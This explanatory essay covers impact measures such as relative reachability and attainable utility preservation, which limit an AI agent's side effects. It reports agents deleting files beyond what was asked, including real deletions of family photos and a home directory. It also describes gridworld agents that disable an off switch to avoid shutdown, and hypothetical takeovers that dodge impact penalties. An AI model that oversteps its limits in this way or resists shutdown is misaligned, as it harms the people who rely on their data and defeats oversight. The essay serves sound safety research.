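# Impact Measures as General Limits on What AI Agents Do: Attainable Utility and Relative Reachability

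## Limits on outcomes and the variables nobody listed

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps and chooses the steps itself, such as sending emails, moving files or placing orders. An operator who does not want to approve each step can instead set an outcome envelope, which is a limit, set in advance, on the effects the agent may have. The agent can act within the envelope without asking. The simplest envelope consists of listed-variable caps, which are ceilings on quantities named beforehand, such as money spent or files deleted. A more ambitious approach is to use an impact measure, a number for how far an agent's action moves the world from a comparison world. It is meant to keep the agent's effects small without anyone first having to name everything that must stay the same. The two best-known proposals are relative reachability and attainable utility preservation.

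### A clean-up that stays within its caps

Suppose a company tells an agent to free 200 gigabytes of its cloud storage. The operator caps the agent's spending at 20 dollars and its deletions at 1,000 files. The agent completes the task within both caps by deleting some old video recordings and a project folder that nobody has opened for three years, which comes to 640 files and costs nothing. One of those files was the only copy of a signing key, the secret file the company uses to mark its software updates as genuine. Customers' devices reject any update without the mark, so the company can no longer repair its product.

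Real clean-ups have gone wrong in similar settings. According to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*, a venture capitalist let Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork tidy his wife's desktop and delete "temporary office files". It removed a folder of more than 15,000 family photos, which he recovered only because Apple keeps deleted files for 30 days. In Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, a developer asked for a script to clear out temporary files. The model tested a safeguard, which correctly flagged his home directory as too dangerous to delete, but the test's clean-up step reused the same variable name and deleted the directory. Both deletions were plain errors, but *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) also found unauthorised changes in ordinary office work, in 15.2% of test runs across 11 leading models.

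The obvious fix is to add a rule. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) imagined almost the same accident, in which a software agent told to bring disk use below 90% deletes irreplaceable files that nobody had copied to tape. They proposed "dont-disturb" constraints, which are statements that no action of the agent may turn from true to false. One of them protects every file that has no copy on tape. Before the agent adds a step to its plan, it checks each effect of the step against each constraint. If an effect would violate a constraint, the agent can copy the file to tape first or look for another way to free the space. If neither works, it refuses the order.

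That rule would have saved the signing key and every other file that existed only once, while a cap on the number of deletions would protect far less. But somebody had to think of backups to write the rule. The same agent could still move the key to a public folder on the internet, and no rule about deletion would stop it. On the morning of an audit, it could also move the company's archive to cheaper storage that takes twelve hours to return a file.

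Better counting closes some gaps. *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (2026), from Amazon's cloud business AWS, gives the example of an agent that places a series of orders, each below the approval threshold, while nobody tracks the total. A cap on the total fixes this because the operator already knew to watch money. With the signing key, the operator had no such knowledge. This problem grows with the agent's abilities, because a stronger agent can affect more of the world and the list of things to limit has to cover more of it. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) describes how a designer starts with a clause against killing anyone, then needs one against imprisoning people, then one against making them unhappy or less free.

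### The frame problem

Researchers often compare this difficulty to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969 for AI programs that reason in formal logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example with two formulas, one for the effect of painting an object and one for the effect of moving it. If a red object is painted blue and then moved from the house to the garden, strict deduction shows that it is in the garden but not that it is blue, because neither formula rules out that moving an object changes its colour. Someone has to add that moving an object doesn't change its colour and that painting it doesn't change its position. With $M$ actions and $N$ properties, this requires almost $M \times N$ extra formulas, or close to 100,000 for a hundred actions and a thousand properties.

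Logicians have more or less solved this narrow problem by assuming that a property stays as it was unless there is evidence that it changed. The link to side effects is an analogy, because the operator wants to require that things stay the same rather than predict which ones will. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes the operator's problem in terms of reward, the score an agent tries to maximise. Designers can specify the task part of the reward fairly well, because the task is what they have in mind. Another part should cover how the agent treats everything else, and designers tend to leave things out of it.

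Here too, it could help to have an agent leave things as they are by default and change only what the task requires. Impact measures try to express this default as a number. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) argues for the default on the grounds that people have already arranged much of their surroundings to suit themselves, so an accidental disturbance is more likely to do harm than good. This holds on average, but a given side effect may still be harmless or even welcome.

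The default also has a weakness, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor found in the logical version. How much an action changes depends on which properties one counts. In Fodor's example, every particle is a "fridgeon" while his fridge is on, so switching the fridge on or off changes a property of every particle in the universe. Amodei and colleagues noticed that a room with a spinning fan is likewise either constant or always changing, depending on how the program represents it.

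### States, actions and rewards

Both measures use the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. A state, $s$, describes the environment at one moment. For the storage agent, it covers every file, where it is, who can read it, and the money spent so far. An action, $a$, is one step, such as deleting a folder. The environment then moves to state $z$ with probability $p(z \mid s,a)$. A policy, $\pi$, is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The reward, $r(s,a)$, is the number the agent receives for taking action $a$ in state $s$, such as one point per gigabyte freed. The no-op, $\varnothing$, means doing nothing for one step. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, assume that the no-op has the same effect as turning the agent off for that step.

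Later rewards count for less than early ones. The discount factor, $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets by how much: at $\gamma = 0.9$, a point that arrives three steps from now is worth about 0.73 points today. The value function gives the most discounted reward the agent can expect to collect from a state if it acts as well as possible from there on:

$$V_r(s) = \max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

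The Q-function does the same for a state together with a first action. The agent takes action $a$ now, good or bad, and acts as well as possible afterwards:

$$Q_r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{z} p(z \mid s,a)\, V_r(z)$$

Both functions carry the subscript $r$ because one can compute them for a goal that the agent is not pursuing. An example is the goal of publishing a software update that customers' devices will accept. The value of the company's storage for that goal falls to zero when the last copy of the signing key disappears, even as the agent's reward for freeing space goes up.

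### A price on change

Krakovna and colleagues write the general form of an impact penalty as the task reward minus a charge for change. At each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \lambda \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

where $s_{t+1}$ is the state that follows the agent's action. The baseline, $s'_{t+1}$, is the comparison world, and it settles what counts as no change. For the storage agent it could be the files as they stood at the start of the job, or the files as they would stand now if the agent had done nothing. The deviation measure, $d$, is the rule that turns the difference between the actual state and the baseline into a number. A crude one counts the files that differ, and under that rule the signing key weighs as much as a holiday snapshot. The penalty weight, $\lambda$ (Krakovna and colleagues write $\beta$), sets how much reward one unit of measured impact costs. Designers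 usually fix it beforehand, though *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight with one that adjusts while the agent runs.

A side effect is a change to the environment that the task does not require, and an impact measure has to separate such changes from the ones people want. In one example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to get from A to B quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. In another, the agent has to make an omelette, which means breaking eggs. Neither the vase nor the eggs can be restored once broken, so a hard rule that the agent must never make its starting state unreachable would also forbid the omelette, however high the reward for it.

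A penalty distinguishes breaking the vase from breaking the eggs by how much the agent gains from each. Suppose either breakage counts as one unit of deviation, the path through the vase saves time worth 2 points, and the omelette is worth 20. For any $\lambda$ between 2 and 20, the agent walks around the vase and breaks the eggs. At $\lambda = 1$ it also breaks the vase, and at $\lambda = 25$ it doesn't make the omelette. Weld and Etzioni remarked in 1994 that the real question about the eggs is how many to break. If the deviation measure rises with each egg, the agent will not break so many that the penalty exceeds the value of the omelette.

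However, nothing in the formula marks the eggs as wanted. The vase survives because the agent can easily go around it. If the vase had blocked the only path to a goal worth 20 points, the agent would have accepted the penalty and broken it.

### Twenty billion questions

The idea of scoring change in general goes back at least to 2012, when Stuart Armstrong asked readers to help make it precise in his post *The mathematics of reduced impact*. He began by observing that if a very powerful AI is free to act, its goal is the most important fact anyone could know about the future. A low-impact AI would then be one whose existence hardly changes our predictions about the future.

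Amodei and colleagues credited that post when they included side effects in a list of practical research problems for machine learning. In their vase example, a robot has to move a box and a vase stands in its way. A designer can penalise breaking the vase, but there are "many different kinds of 'vase'", from the electrical sockets to the walls. An objective that covers only one aspect of the environment leaves the agent indifferent to the rest, and the agent may cause a major disruption for a tiny gain on the task. They suggested penalising change to the environment or giving the agent a limited "budget" of impact, and noted that the hard part was defining change.

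Armstrong and Levinstein offered the most detailed early definition. Their agent maximises $U = u - \mu R$, where $u$ is the task score, $R$ is the penalty and $\mu$ is a weight that plays the same role as $\lambda$. They put an upper bound on $u$ so that the agent cannot justify unlimited impact by unlimited success. Their baseline is a world in which the AI was never turned on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine that the start signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. $X$ is the event that the signal gets through, and $\neg X$ is the event that it fails. This baseline creates problems, such as giving the agent a reason to undo its own useful work.

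The two worlds will differ in the position of countless atoms whatever the AI does, so Armstrong and Levinstein compare them only in coarse facts. Their examples are the air pressure in Dhaka, the average brightness of the night at the South Pole, the speed at which Jupiter's moon Io rotates and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They wanted millions or billions of these, and titled the proposal "Twenty billion questions". Each possible combination of answers, $v$, has one probability if the AI is on and another if it is off, and the penalty is the largest gap between them:

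$$R = \max_{v} \left| P(v \mid X) - P(v \mid \neg X) \right|$$

Nobody has to measure the variables, because the AI estimates both probabilities. Chaotic effects that the AI can't foresee mostly don't add to the penalty. If the AI makes breakfast for a fickle voter who then swings a close election, and the AI could not have foreseen this, the two probabilities stay close together and the penalty stays low. The designers do have to leave out variables too closely tied to whether the AI is on, such as its electricity use.

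These variables serve a different purpose from the operator's caps. The list includes the rotation of Io, which nobody cares about, because an AI that seized great power would find it hard to leave all of a billion assorted facts undisturbed. If each variable can take ten values, $N$ of them give $10^N$ combinations, so every addition makes evasion harder. This argument is reasonable for a takeover of the world, but it is little use for the storage agent, because losing one company's signing key would leave Dhaka, the South Pole, Io and very probably Shanghai as they were.

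Armstrong's proposal still depends on a list of variables. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) restates it in terms of states and actions, as a comparison of $N$ features that someone has to choose in advance. Armstrong conceded in his 2012 post that the method was not foolproof, because an AI could in theory take over the cosmos while keeping the listed figures steady, or tamper with the way it learns them. A commenter feared an even worse result if every difference were heavily penalized, with the AI deploying nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel out its own butterfly effects.

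Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation try to do without such a list by measuring, respectively, which states the agent could still reach and how well it could still pursue other goals. Losing a signing key might then raise the impact score even if nobody had thought of signing keys. It is unclear how far this frees the designer from deciding what matters. Victoria Krakovna, the lead author of the work on relative reachability, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that an impact measure probably cannot be both neutral about human values and useful. Naiff and Goel illustrate what neutrality could lead to with an AI that scores impact by displaced mass. It may calculate that its actions will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years, and the death of every human would add very little to its score by comparison.

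The operator of the storage agent can accept a measure that contains some human judgement, but she needs the penalty to rise before the agent does serious damage of a kind she never described. Can a penalty on general change limit consequences that nobody modelled?

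## How the two measures score a change

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation are agent-relative measures, meaning they score a change by how it affects the agent's own options.

### Reachability and the way back

Krakovna and colleagues begin with a single pair of states. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

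where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the agent needs to get from $x$ to $y$ under policy $\pi$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor for delay. If the agent can never get there, the reachability is 0, and every state reaches itself with a value of 1. The same number is a value function for a very simple goal, in which the agent earns one point on arriving at $y$ and nothing otherwise.

When $\gamma_r = 1$, delay does not affect reachability, and $R(x;y)$ is the highest probability with which the agent can ever reach $y$. In this undiscounted version, a file that takes twelve hours to retrieve is as reachable as one on the desktop.

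The most natural way to turn reachability into a deviation measure is to ask how hard it would be to get from the actual state $s_t$ back to the baseline state $s'_t$. Krakovna and colleagues call this unreachability:

$$d_{UR}(s_t; s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$$

Earlier work on safe exploration, which tries to keep agents from making irrecoverable mistakes while they learn, had already used the reachability of the starting state as a constraint. But unreachability jumps to its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so an agent that has broken one vase receives the same penalty whether or not it breaks ninety-nine more. Similarly, if the storage agent has permanently deleted one worthless recording, deleting the signing key as well adds nothing to its penalty.

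### The box in the corner

Krakovna and colleagues tested this flaw in a gridworld, a small simulated room where the agent moves one square at a time. In the room called Box, a box blocks the way to the goal. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box down into a corner and can never get it out. On a slightly longer path, the agent pushes the box to the right and could later push it back. Most people would call only the shorter path destructive, but neither path is strictly reversible, because after pushing the box back, the agent stands on the other side of it and can't restore the exact starting position.

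The agent earned 50 points for reaching the goal and lost one point per move. It trained for 10,000 episodes with each penalty, and the researchers tried eight penalty weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the best. They scaled performance so that taking the longer path scored 1 and ending with the box in the corner scored 0. An agent without any penalty scored 0. Under all three baselines tested, the agent also scored 0 with the unreachability penalty, but came close to 1 with relative reachability or attainable utility. A better weight would not have helped the unreachability agent, since both paths incur the full penalty and it has no reason to take the longer one.

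*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) later found the same failure with a reward in place of a penalty. An agent rewarded for staying able to return to its starting state pushed the box into the corner too. The paper also tested this agent in rooms with two or three coins to collect and as many boxes in the way. Coins disappear when collected, so after the first coin the agent couldn't return to its starting state and had no more of that reward to lose. It then pushed boxes against walls to reach the other coins faster, and caused as many side effects as an agent without the reward. In the two-box room, an agent rewarded for keeping a wide range of future tasks possible caused no side effects.

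### Relative reachability

Relative reachability replaces the question of whether the agent can get back to one particular state with a question about every state:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \sum_{y \in \mathcal{S}} \frac{\max\big(0,\; R(s'_t; y) - R(s_t; y)\big)}{|\mathcal{S}|}$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all states and $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. The score is the average, over all states $y$, of how much less reachable $y$ is from the agent's current state than from the baseline. If $y$ has become easier to reach, it counts as zero. In Box, pushing the box into the corner cuts off every state with the box anywhere else, while pushing it to the right cuts off far fewer.

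A world with two vases and a door is small enough to work through by hand. Vase A and vase B can each be intact or broken, and the door can be open or closed, which makes $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ states. The agent can open and close the door any number of times, but it can't mend a vase. At the start, both vases are intact and the door is closed. In the baseline, the agent does nothing, so the state doesn't change.

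With undiscounted reachability, the agent can reach all eight states from the start. If it breaks vase A, it can no longer reach the four states in which A is intact, so the score is 4/8. If it breaks both vases, it can reach only two states (door open and door closed), so the score is 6/8. Opening the door scores 0 because the agent can close it again. With $\gamma_r = 0.9$, opening the door scores about 0.045 because it puts every state with a closed door one step further away, compared with 0.45 for breaking vase A.

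In the formula, gains in one place don't cancel losses in another. Suppose vase A would have broken anyway, and the agent saves it but breaks vase B. The agent can reach four states in either world. The score is still 2/8, because it can no longer reach the two states in which A is broken and B is intact. Krakovna and colleagues contrast this with empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its environment as a whole. If an agent destroys one object but gains another, its empowerment may stay the same, so a penalty on lost empowerment would not count the destruction.

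### Attainable utility

The attainable utility of a goal is its value function, $V_r(s)$. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) uses a set of auxiliary reward functions, which are goals the agent does not pursue and are used only to measure whether its abilities have changed.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) motivates attainable utility preservation with the example of a factory robot. Its designers give it a reward function, watch what it does, notice a mistake and correct the reward. The correction doesn't help if the robot has already broken equipment needed for the right objective. The designers can't protect that objective directly because they don't yet know what it is. But broken equipment or paint on the floor would interfere with many objectives, so if the robot stays able to pursue many other goals, it will probably also stay able to pursue the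 right one.

For a state $s$, an action $a$ and a set $\mathcal{R}$ of auxiliary reward functions, they define

$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a) = \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \big| Q_r(s,a) - Q_r(s,\varnothing) \big|$$

Each term compares how much reward the agent could collect for one goal after taking action $a$ with how much it could collect after doing nothing for one step. Doing nothing therefore always has a penalty of zero.

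The size of this sum depends on the units of the auxiliary rewards, which are arbitrary. To remove them, Turner and his co-authors divide by the total the agent could collect after doing nothing ($R(s,a)$ is the task reward):

$$\text{SCALE}(s) = \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} Q_r(s,\varnothing) \qquad\quad R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{PENALTY}(s,a)}{\text{SCALE}(s)}$$

Multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten now changes nothing. An action that leaves the agent unable to collect anything for any auxiliary goal has a PENALTY equal to SCALE, so it reduces the agent's reward by exactly $\lambda$. Adding the same positive constant to every auxiliary reward raises SCALE but leaves PENALTY unchanged, so the same damage reduces the agent's reward by less. Designers can avoid this by dividing by the penalty of some mild action instead. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the 2018 post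 that introduced AUP, proposed using the impact of switching on a device that makes one paperclip with a tiny amount of energy as the unit. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, dropped SCALE and divided by the number of auxiliary goals.

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals in the world with two vases and a door. One gives a point for every step that begins with vase A intact, and the other for every step that begins with the door open. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a point at every step has a total value of $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. At the start, the vase goal has a value of 10. The door goal has a value of 9, because the door is closed and the agent gets no point for the first step, when it opens the door.

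Krakovna and colleagues compare the values of the two states directly and take the average:

$$d_{AU}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|} \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \left| V_r(s'_t) - V_r(s_t) \right|$$

Breaking vase A lowers the vase goal from 10 to 0 and leaves the door goal at 9, so attainable utility changes by 5 on average. Opening the door raises the door goal from 9 to 10 and leaves the vase goal unchanged, for an average change of 0.5. The Q-functions in the AUP penalty measure the same changes from one step earlier, which reduces the averages to 4.5 and 0.45. Summed over the two goals, the changes are 9 and 0.9. Dividing these by SCALE, which is 18.1 here, gives a penalty of about $0.50\lambda$ for breaking the vase and $0.05\lambda$ for opening the door.

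Attainable utility gives no penalty for breaking vase B, because neither goal involves it. Relative reachability gives breaking either vase the same score, 4/8, and doesn't require anyone to choose goals.

### One formula for both

Krakovna and colleagues point out that the two measures have the same structure. They call the family value-difference measures:

$$d_{VD}(s_t; s'_t) = \sum_{x} w_x \, f\big(V_x(s'_t) - V_x(s_t)\big)$$

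The index $x$ runs over the things the agent might want, $V_x$ is how well the agent could do at $x$, $w_x$ is a weight, and $f$ turns each difference into a contribution to the score. In relative reachability, $x$ runs over states, $V_x$ is the reachability of each state, every weight is $1/|\mathcal{S}|$, and $f(d) = \max(d, 0)$ counts decreases and ignores increases. In attainable utility, $x$ runs over reward functions, every weight is $1/|\mathcal{R}|$, and $f(d) = |d|$ counts both decreases and increases. Naiff and Goel fit SCALE into the same formula by treating it as part of the weight.

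Attainable utility generalises relative reachability if it has one auxiliary goal for each state, which gives one point, once only, for reaching that state. Relative reachability does not generalise attainable utility, because a goal such as keeping the floor clean for as long as possible doesn't correspond to reaching any one state. Lindner and colleagues describe the difference as one between counting states and comparing values.

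The parts are also interchangeable. A designer can apply the absolute difference to reachability or count only decreases in attainable utility, and Krakovna and colleagues tested both combinations. A result credited to one measure may therefore come from $f$ or from the baseline.

### A hundred vases

Krakovna and colleagues call relative reachability sensitive to magnitude, because, unlike unreachability, it keeps rising as the agent does more irreversible damage. But it rises very unevenly. In the small world, the first vase cost 4/8 and the second added only 2/8. With a hundred vases there are $2^{100}$ combinations of intact and broken, and each broken vase halves the number that the agent can still reach. After it has broken $k$ of them, the undiscounted score is

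$$d_{RR} = 1 - 2^{-k}$$

On a scale from 0 to 1, breaking the first vase adds 0.5 to the score and breaking the second adds 0.25. After ten vases the score is 0.999, and the other ninety together add less than 0.001. More damage always scores higher, so the measure is literally sensitive to magnitude, but an agent whose task requires breaking ten vases has almost no incentive to spare the rest. This is close to the flaw that relative reachability was meant to fix.

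In the storage agent's case, suppose that a state is just a record of which files exist, and that none of the 640 deleted files has a copy or can be recreated. The first file the agent deletes then adds 0.5 to the score, whether it is the signing key or a blurred holiday snapshot. If the agent deletes the key last, that deletion adds $2^{-640}$.

This happens because every state gets the same weight. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving each state its own weight, since people care much more about being able to reach some states than others, and thought an agent could learn these weights from human feedback. In their 2020 paper, they replaced the weights with a probability distribution over the tasks people might set next. In deterministic worlds, this method gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability. They used a uniform distribution, $1/|\mathcal{S}|$ for every state,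 and again left learning the distribution from people to future work.

The right weights would make the penalty count each broken vase equally again. If the weight were split evenly among a hundred states, each with a different vase as the only one intact, every broken vase would add exactly 1/100 to the penalty. Weights could also protect the signing key. If half of the total weight lay on the state in which the key is the only one of the 640 files left, deleting the key would add at least 0.5 to the penalty at any point in the job, because deleting the other files never puts that state out of reach. But whoever sets such a weight has to know that the key matters, and the operator did not. Feedback from people would help only if it covered signing keys or something similar enough.

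### Why the agent pays for gains

When the agent opens the door in the small world, it gets better at one auxiliary goal and stays equally good at the other. The 0.5 penalty therefore comes entirely from the improvement, and a rule that counted only decreases would give a score of 0.

Penalising increases in attainable utility discourages an agent from becoming more capable of things people might later ask of it. *Towards a New Impact Measure* defends this choice by distinguishing two ways of having an impact. An agent can use up resources, which leaves less for every other goal. It can also acquire resources or abilities that help with almost any goal, such as money, computing power or protection from being switched off. A plan to seize control of a data centre might increase the attainable utility of every auxiliary goal, in which case a penalty on decreases alone would not apply to it.

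Turner and colleagues make the argument with an off switch, which designers need so they can stop the agent and correct it. Suppose the agent expects to be shut down at the next step unless it disables the switch. A switched-off agent collects nothing, so after a no-op the auxiliary goals are all worth 0. If the agent disables the switch, a goal that pays one point per step is worth 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$. No goal is worth less than it would be after the no-op, so a decrease-only rule scores the action 0, while the absolute difference is 10.

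One test used a gridworld called Correction, where the simulation shuts the agent down unless it disables a switch within its first two steps. The agent can't reach its goal in time without disabling the switch, so the best outcome is that it leaves the switch alone and doesn't finish the task. The AUP agent did this. A version of AUP that counted only decreases in attainable utility disabled the switch, as did an agent using relative reachability.

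However, two versions of AUP that penalised absolute change also disabled the switch unless $\lambda$ was greater than 1. One looked only a single step ahead. Its penalty compares how well the agent could do on each auxiliary goal after disabling the switch now with how well it could do after waiting one step, when it would still have time to disable the switch. The researchers calculated that this reduces the penalty for a goal of staying switched on from $1/(1-\gamma)$ to 1, or from 250 to 1 at the discount factor they used. The other compared everything with the starting state. The successful agent also simulated the following steps, so penalising absolute change was not enough by itself.

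Krakovna and colleagues ran the same kind of test with their own agents. When the baseline was a world where the agent had never acted, agents with the decrease-only version of either relative reachability or attainable utility disabled the switch, and agents with the absolute version of either did not. This is good evidence that $f$ caused the difference, because changing it had the same effect on both measures. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent stayed away from the switch under all their penalties, contrary to what Turner and colleagues found. The pattern also failed to hold in another gridworld, where an interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode continues. So whether a penalty stops the agent from disabling the switch depends partly on how the simulation represents being switched off.

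Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can also hinder an agent from making changes that people want. If the storage agent set up a reliable backup system, many auxiliary goals would become easier to achieve, and the measure would penalise the agent for all of these gains.

Later theoretical work doesn't settle which rule is right. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) concede that the choice "remains more of an art than a science". They studied an agent that learns its true objective only after a delay, and showed that its best policy balances the reward it expects now against its ability to pursue a range of objectives later. The resulting formula looks much like AUP but has no absolute value, so it penalizes the agent for losing abilities and rewards it for gaining them. In a separate experiment, they removed the absolute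 value from AUP with the signs reversed, penalizing gains and rewarding losses. This agent behaved exactly like the ordinary AUP agent in the two gridworlds they used. Neither gridworld has an off switch, and both are evidently too simple to show which rule is better.

Designers can also protect the off switch separately from the impact penalty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks five objectives in strict order, so that no gain on a lower one can make up for a loss on a higher one. Keeping the off switch within human reach is its own objective, and it ranks above an AUP-style penalty, which comes fourth, just above the task.

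### Random goals

The most surprising result in *Conservative Agency* is that random auxiliary goals worked, even though they contain no information about what people want. This is surprising because the score can depend on the choice of goals, as it did for vase B. For each auxiliary goal, Turner and colleagues gave every state of the gridworld a random reward between 0 and 1. Such a goal might give a reward of 0.83 when the agent stands in the top left square with the crate next to it, and 0.12 when it stands one square further down.

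They used 30 such goals by default and tested the agent in five rooms. One room, Options, has the same layout as Box, with a crate in place of the box. In another, Damage, a person walks back and forth across the agent's path. When it simulated steps ahead, the AUP agent achieved the best outcome in all five rooms, although nobody had told it that crates, people or off switches mattered. When they varied the number of auxiliary goals in Options, five were enough.

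Turner and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between the values of different goals. If the goals were unrelated, it would probably take an enormous number of draws to find one that resembled "don't have side effects". But a handful can stand in for the rest if the same kinds of damage make most goals harder to achieve. Someone who goes hiking, for example, can't get to the airport as quickly, whatever they wanted to do there. The 2018 post had suggested that power is a common currency for all goals.

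In the small world with the vases, for example, breaking a vase makes half of the states unreachable. The highest-reward state for a random goal has a one in two chance of being among them. With five random goals, the chance that at least one of these highest-reward states is lost is $1 - (1/2)^5$, or about 97%.

Turner and colleagues later tested how well this protects goals that were not in the auxiliary set. They let an AUP agent act for ten steps, then gave it one of 1,000 new random objectives and measured how well it could do compared with an agent that had no penalty. In Options, the AUP agent did better on 78% of the objectives. In Damage, it did better on only 49%, with a median difference of almost zero, and the researchers were unsure why. In both rooms, the AUP agent did far better on the objective the designers intended, which was to reach the goal without the side effect.

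Using random goals also gives the hundred vases a very different score. Suppose a patient agent, with $\gamma$ close to 1, can move to any of $m$ states and stay there. If the states have independent random rewards between 0 and 1, the highest reward is $m/(m+1)$ on average. With all the vases intact, $m$ is $2^{100}$ and this average is almost exactly 1. After the agent breaks one vase, the best state for a random goal has a one in two chance of becoming unreachable, but $2^{99}$ states remain and the best of those is practically as good.

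The table compares three ways of scoring the damage. For attainable utility, it shows the average loss in value, scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 1.

| Vases broken, out of 100 | Relative reachability | Attainable utility with one goal per vase | Attainable utility with random goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 | almost 0 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.10 | almost 0 |
| 90 | almost 1 | 0.90 | 0.001 |
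| 99 | almost 1 | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

When AUP's auxiliary goals are random, breaking the first ninety vases adds almost nothing to the penalty, and the last few account for nearly all of it. Relative reachability does the opposite, with the first few vases accounting for most of the penalty. Only AUP with a separate goal for each vase counts them equally. *Towards a New Impact Measure* lists penalising impact in proportion to its size among AUP's properties, but whether AUP does so depends on the auxiliary goals, and the goals that achieve it here specify each vase individually.

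Random rewards on single states are an extreme case, because they give unrelated rewards to two rooms that differ by only one vase. Goals that give similar rewards to similar states would behave differently. Still, five random goals sufficed in gridworlds with only dozens of states, where the loss of a large share of them is noticeable. That result doesn't by itself show that five random goals would be enough to detect one missing file among millions.

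### What reversible steps cost

An impact measure would be of little use if the agent had to pay heavily for every door it opened. Turner and colleagues proved in 2020 that AUP can't charge much for a step that the agent can quickly undo. Suppose the agent can certainly get from state $s$ to state $s'$ in $k_1$ steps and back again in $k_2$. Then for every goal with rewards between 0 and 1,

$$\left| V_R(s) - V_R(s') \right| \;\le\; \frac{1 - \gamma^{\max(k_1, k_2)}}{1-\gamma} \;<\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

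The proof relies on the agent always being able to move to the other state and carry on from there. At worst, it receives no reward on the way, while it would have received the maximum at every step had it started in the other state. The difference therefore can't exceed the reward it misses on the way plus the value lost by delaying all later rewards.

For the door, both $k_1$ and $k_2$ are 1, and at $\gamma = 0.9$ the bound is 1. The attainable value of keeping the door open changed by exactly that much, from 9 to 10. The attainable value of keeping vase A intact fell by 10 when the vase broke, the most that any such goal can lose at this discount factor. A penalty on every difference from the starting state doesn't distinguish changes that are easy to undo from permanent ones. If an agent moves crates out of its way and puts them back later, AUP penalizes it only slightly, but the cruder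 penalty applies in full for as long as the crates are out of place.

The penalty for a reversible action depends on the discount factor and on how long a step lasts. Suppose the storage agent moves the company's archive to the cheaper storage that takes twelve hours to return a file. If a step lasts one minute, reversing the move takes 720 steps. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the bound is practically 10, the same as for permanent loss, so the theorem no longer guarantees a low penalty. At $\gamma = 0.999$ the bound is about 513 out of a possible 1,000, so an agent with a longer horizon distinguishes better between a delay and a permanent loss.

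The theorem sets only an upper limit on the score, and that limit is low for steps that are easy to reverse. Steps that are hard to reverse can also score low. Breaking vase B was permanent, but it scored zero with the two auxiliary goals above.

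## When a penalty amounts to a limit

An outcome envelope sets a fixed limit on an agent's effects. An impact penalty instead subtracts $\lambda$ from the agent's reward for each unit of impact, so the agent will still cause any amount of impact that earns enough reward to outweigh the penalty. But if the possible reward is small compared with $\lambda$, the penalty also limits the agent's impact, and a short calculation gives that limit.

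### From a price to a ceiling

Let $G(\pi)$ be the total task reward an agent can expect under policy $\pi$, and $I(\pi)$ the total impact it can expect, added up over all steps. Its penalised reward is $G(\pi) - \lambda I(\pi)$. If doing nothing from start to finish costs no penalty, an idle agent receives $G(\varnothing)$. An agent that does at least as well as that satisfies

$$G(\pi) - \lambda I(\pi) \;\ge\; G(\varnothing)$$

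Let $B$ be the most task reward that any policy can gain over doing nothing. Rearranging gives

$$I(\pi) \;\le\; \frac{G(\pi) - G(\varnothing)}{\lambda} \;\le\; \frac{B}{\lambda}$$

The agent doesn't have to be optimal for this to hold. It only has to do no worse than an idle one.

This is a ceiling on average impact, but the operator cares more about how likely a serious harm is. Suppose every run that contains a serious harm has a total impact of at least $\kappa$. Impact is never negative, so a harm with probability $P$ contributes at least $P\kappa$ to the average, and therefore

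$$P(\text{serious harm}) \;\le\; \frac{B}{\lambda\kappa}$$

With $B = 1$, $\kappa = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 10$, the probability of serious harm is at most 20%. Lowering this bound to 1% requires $\lambda = 200$.

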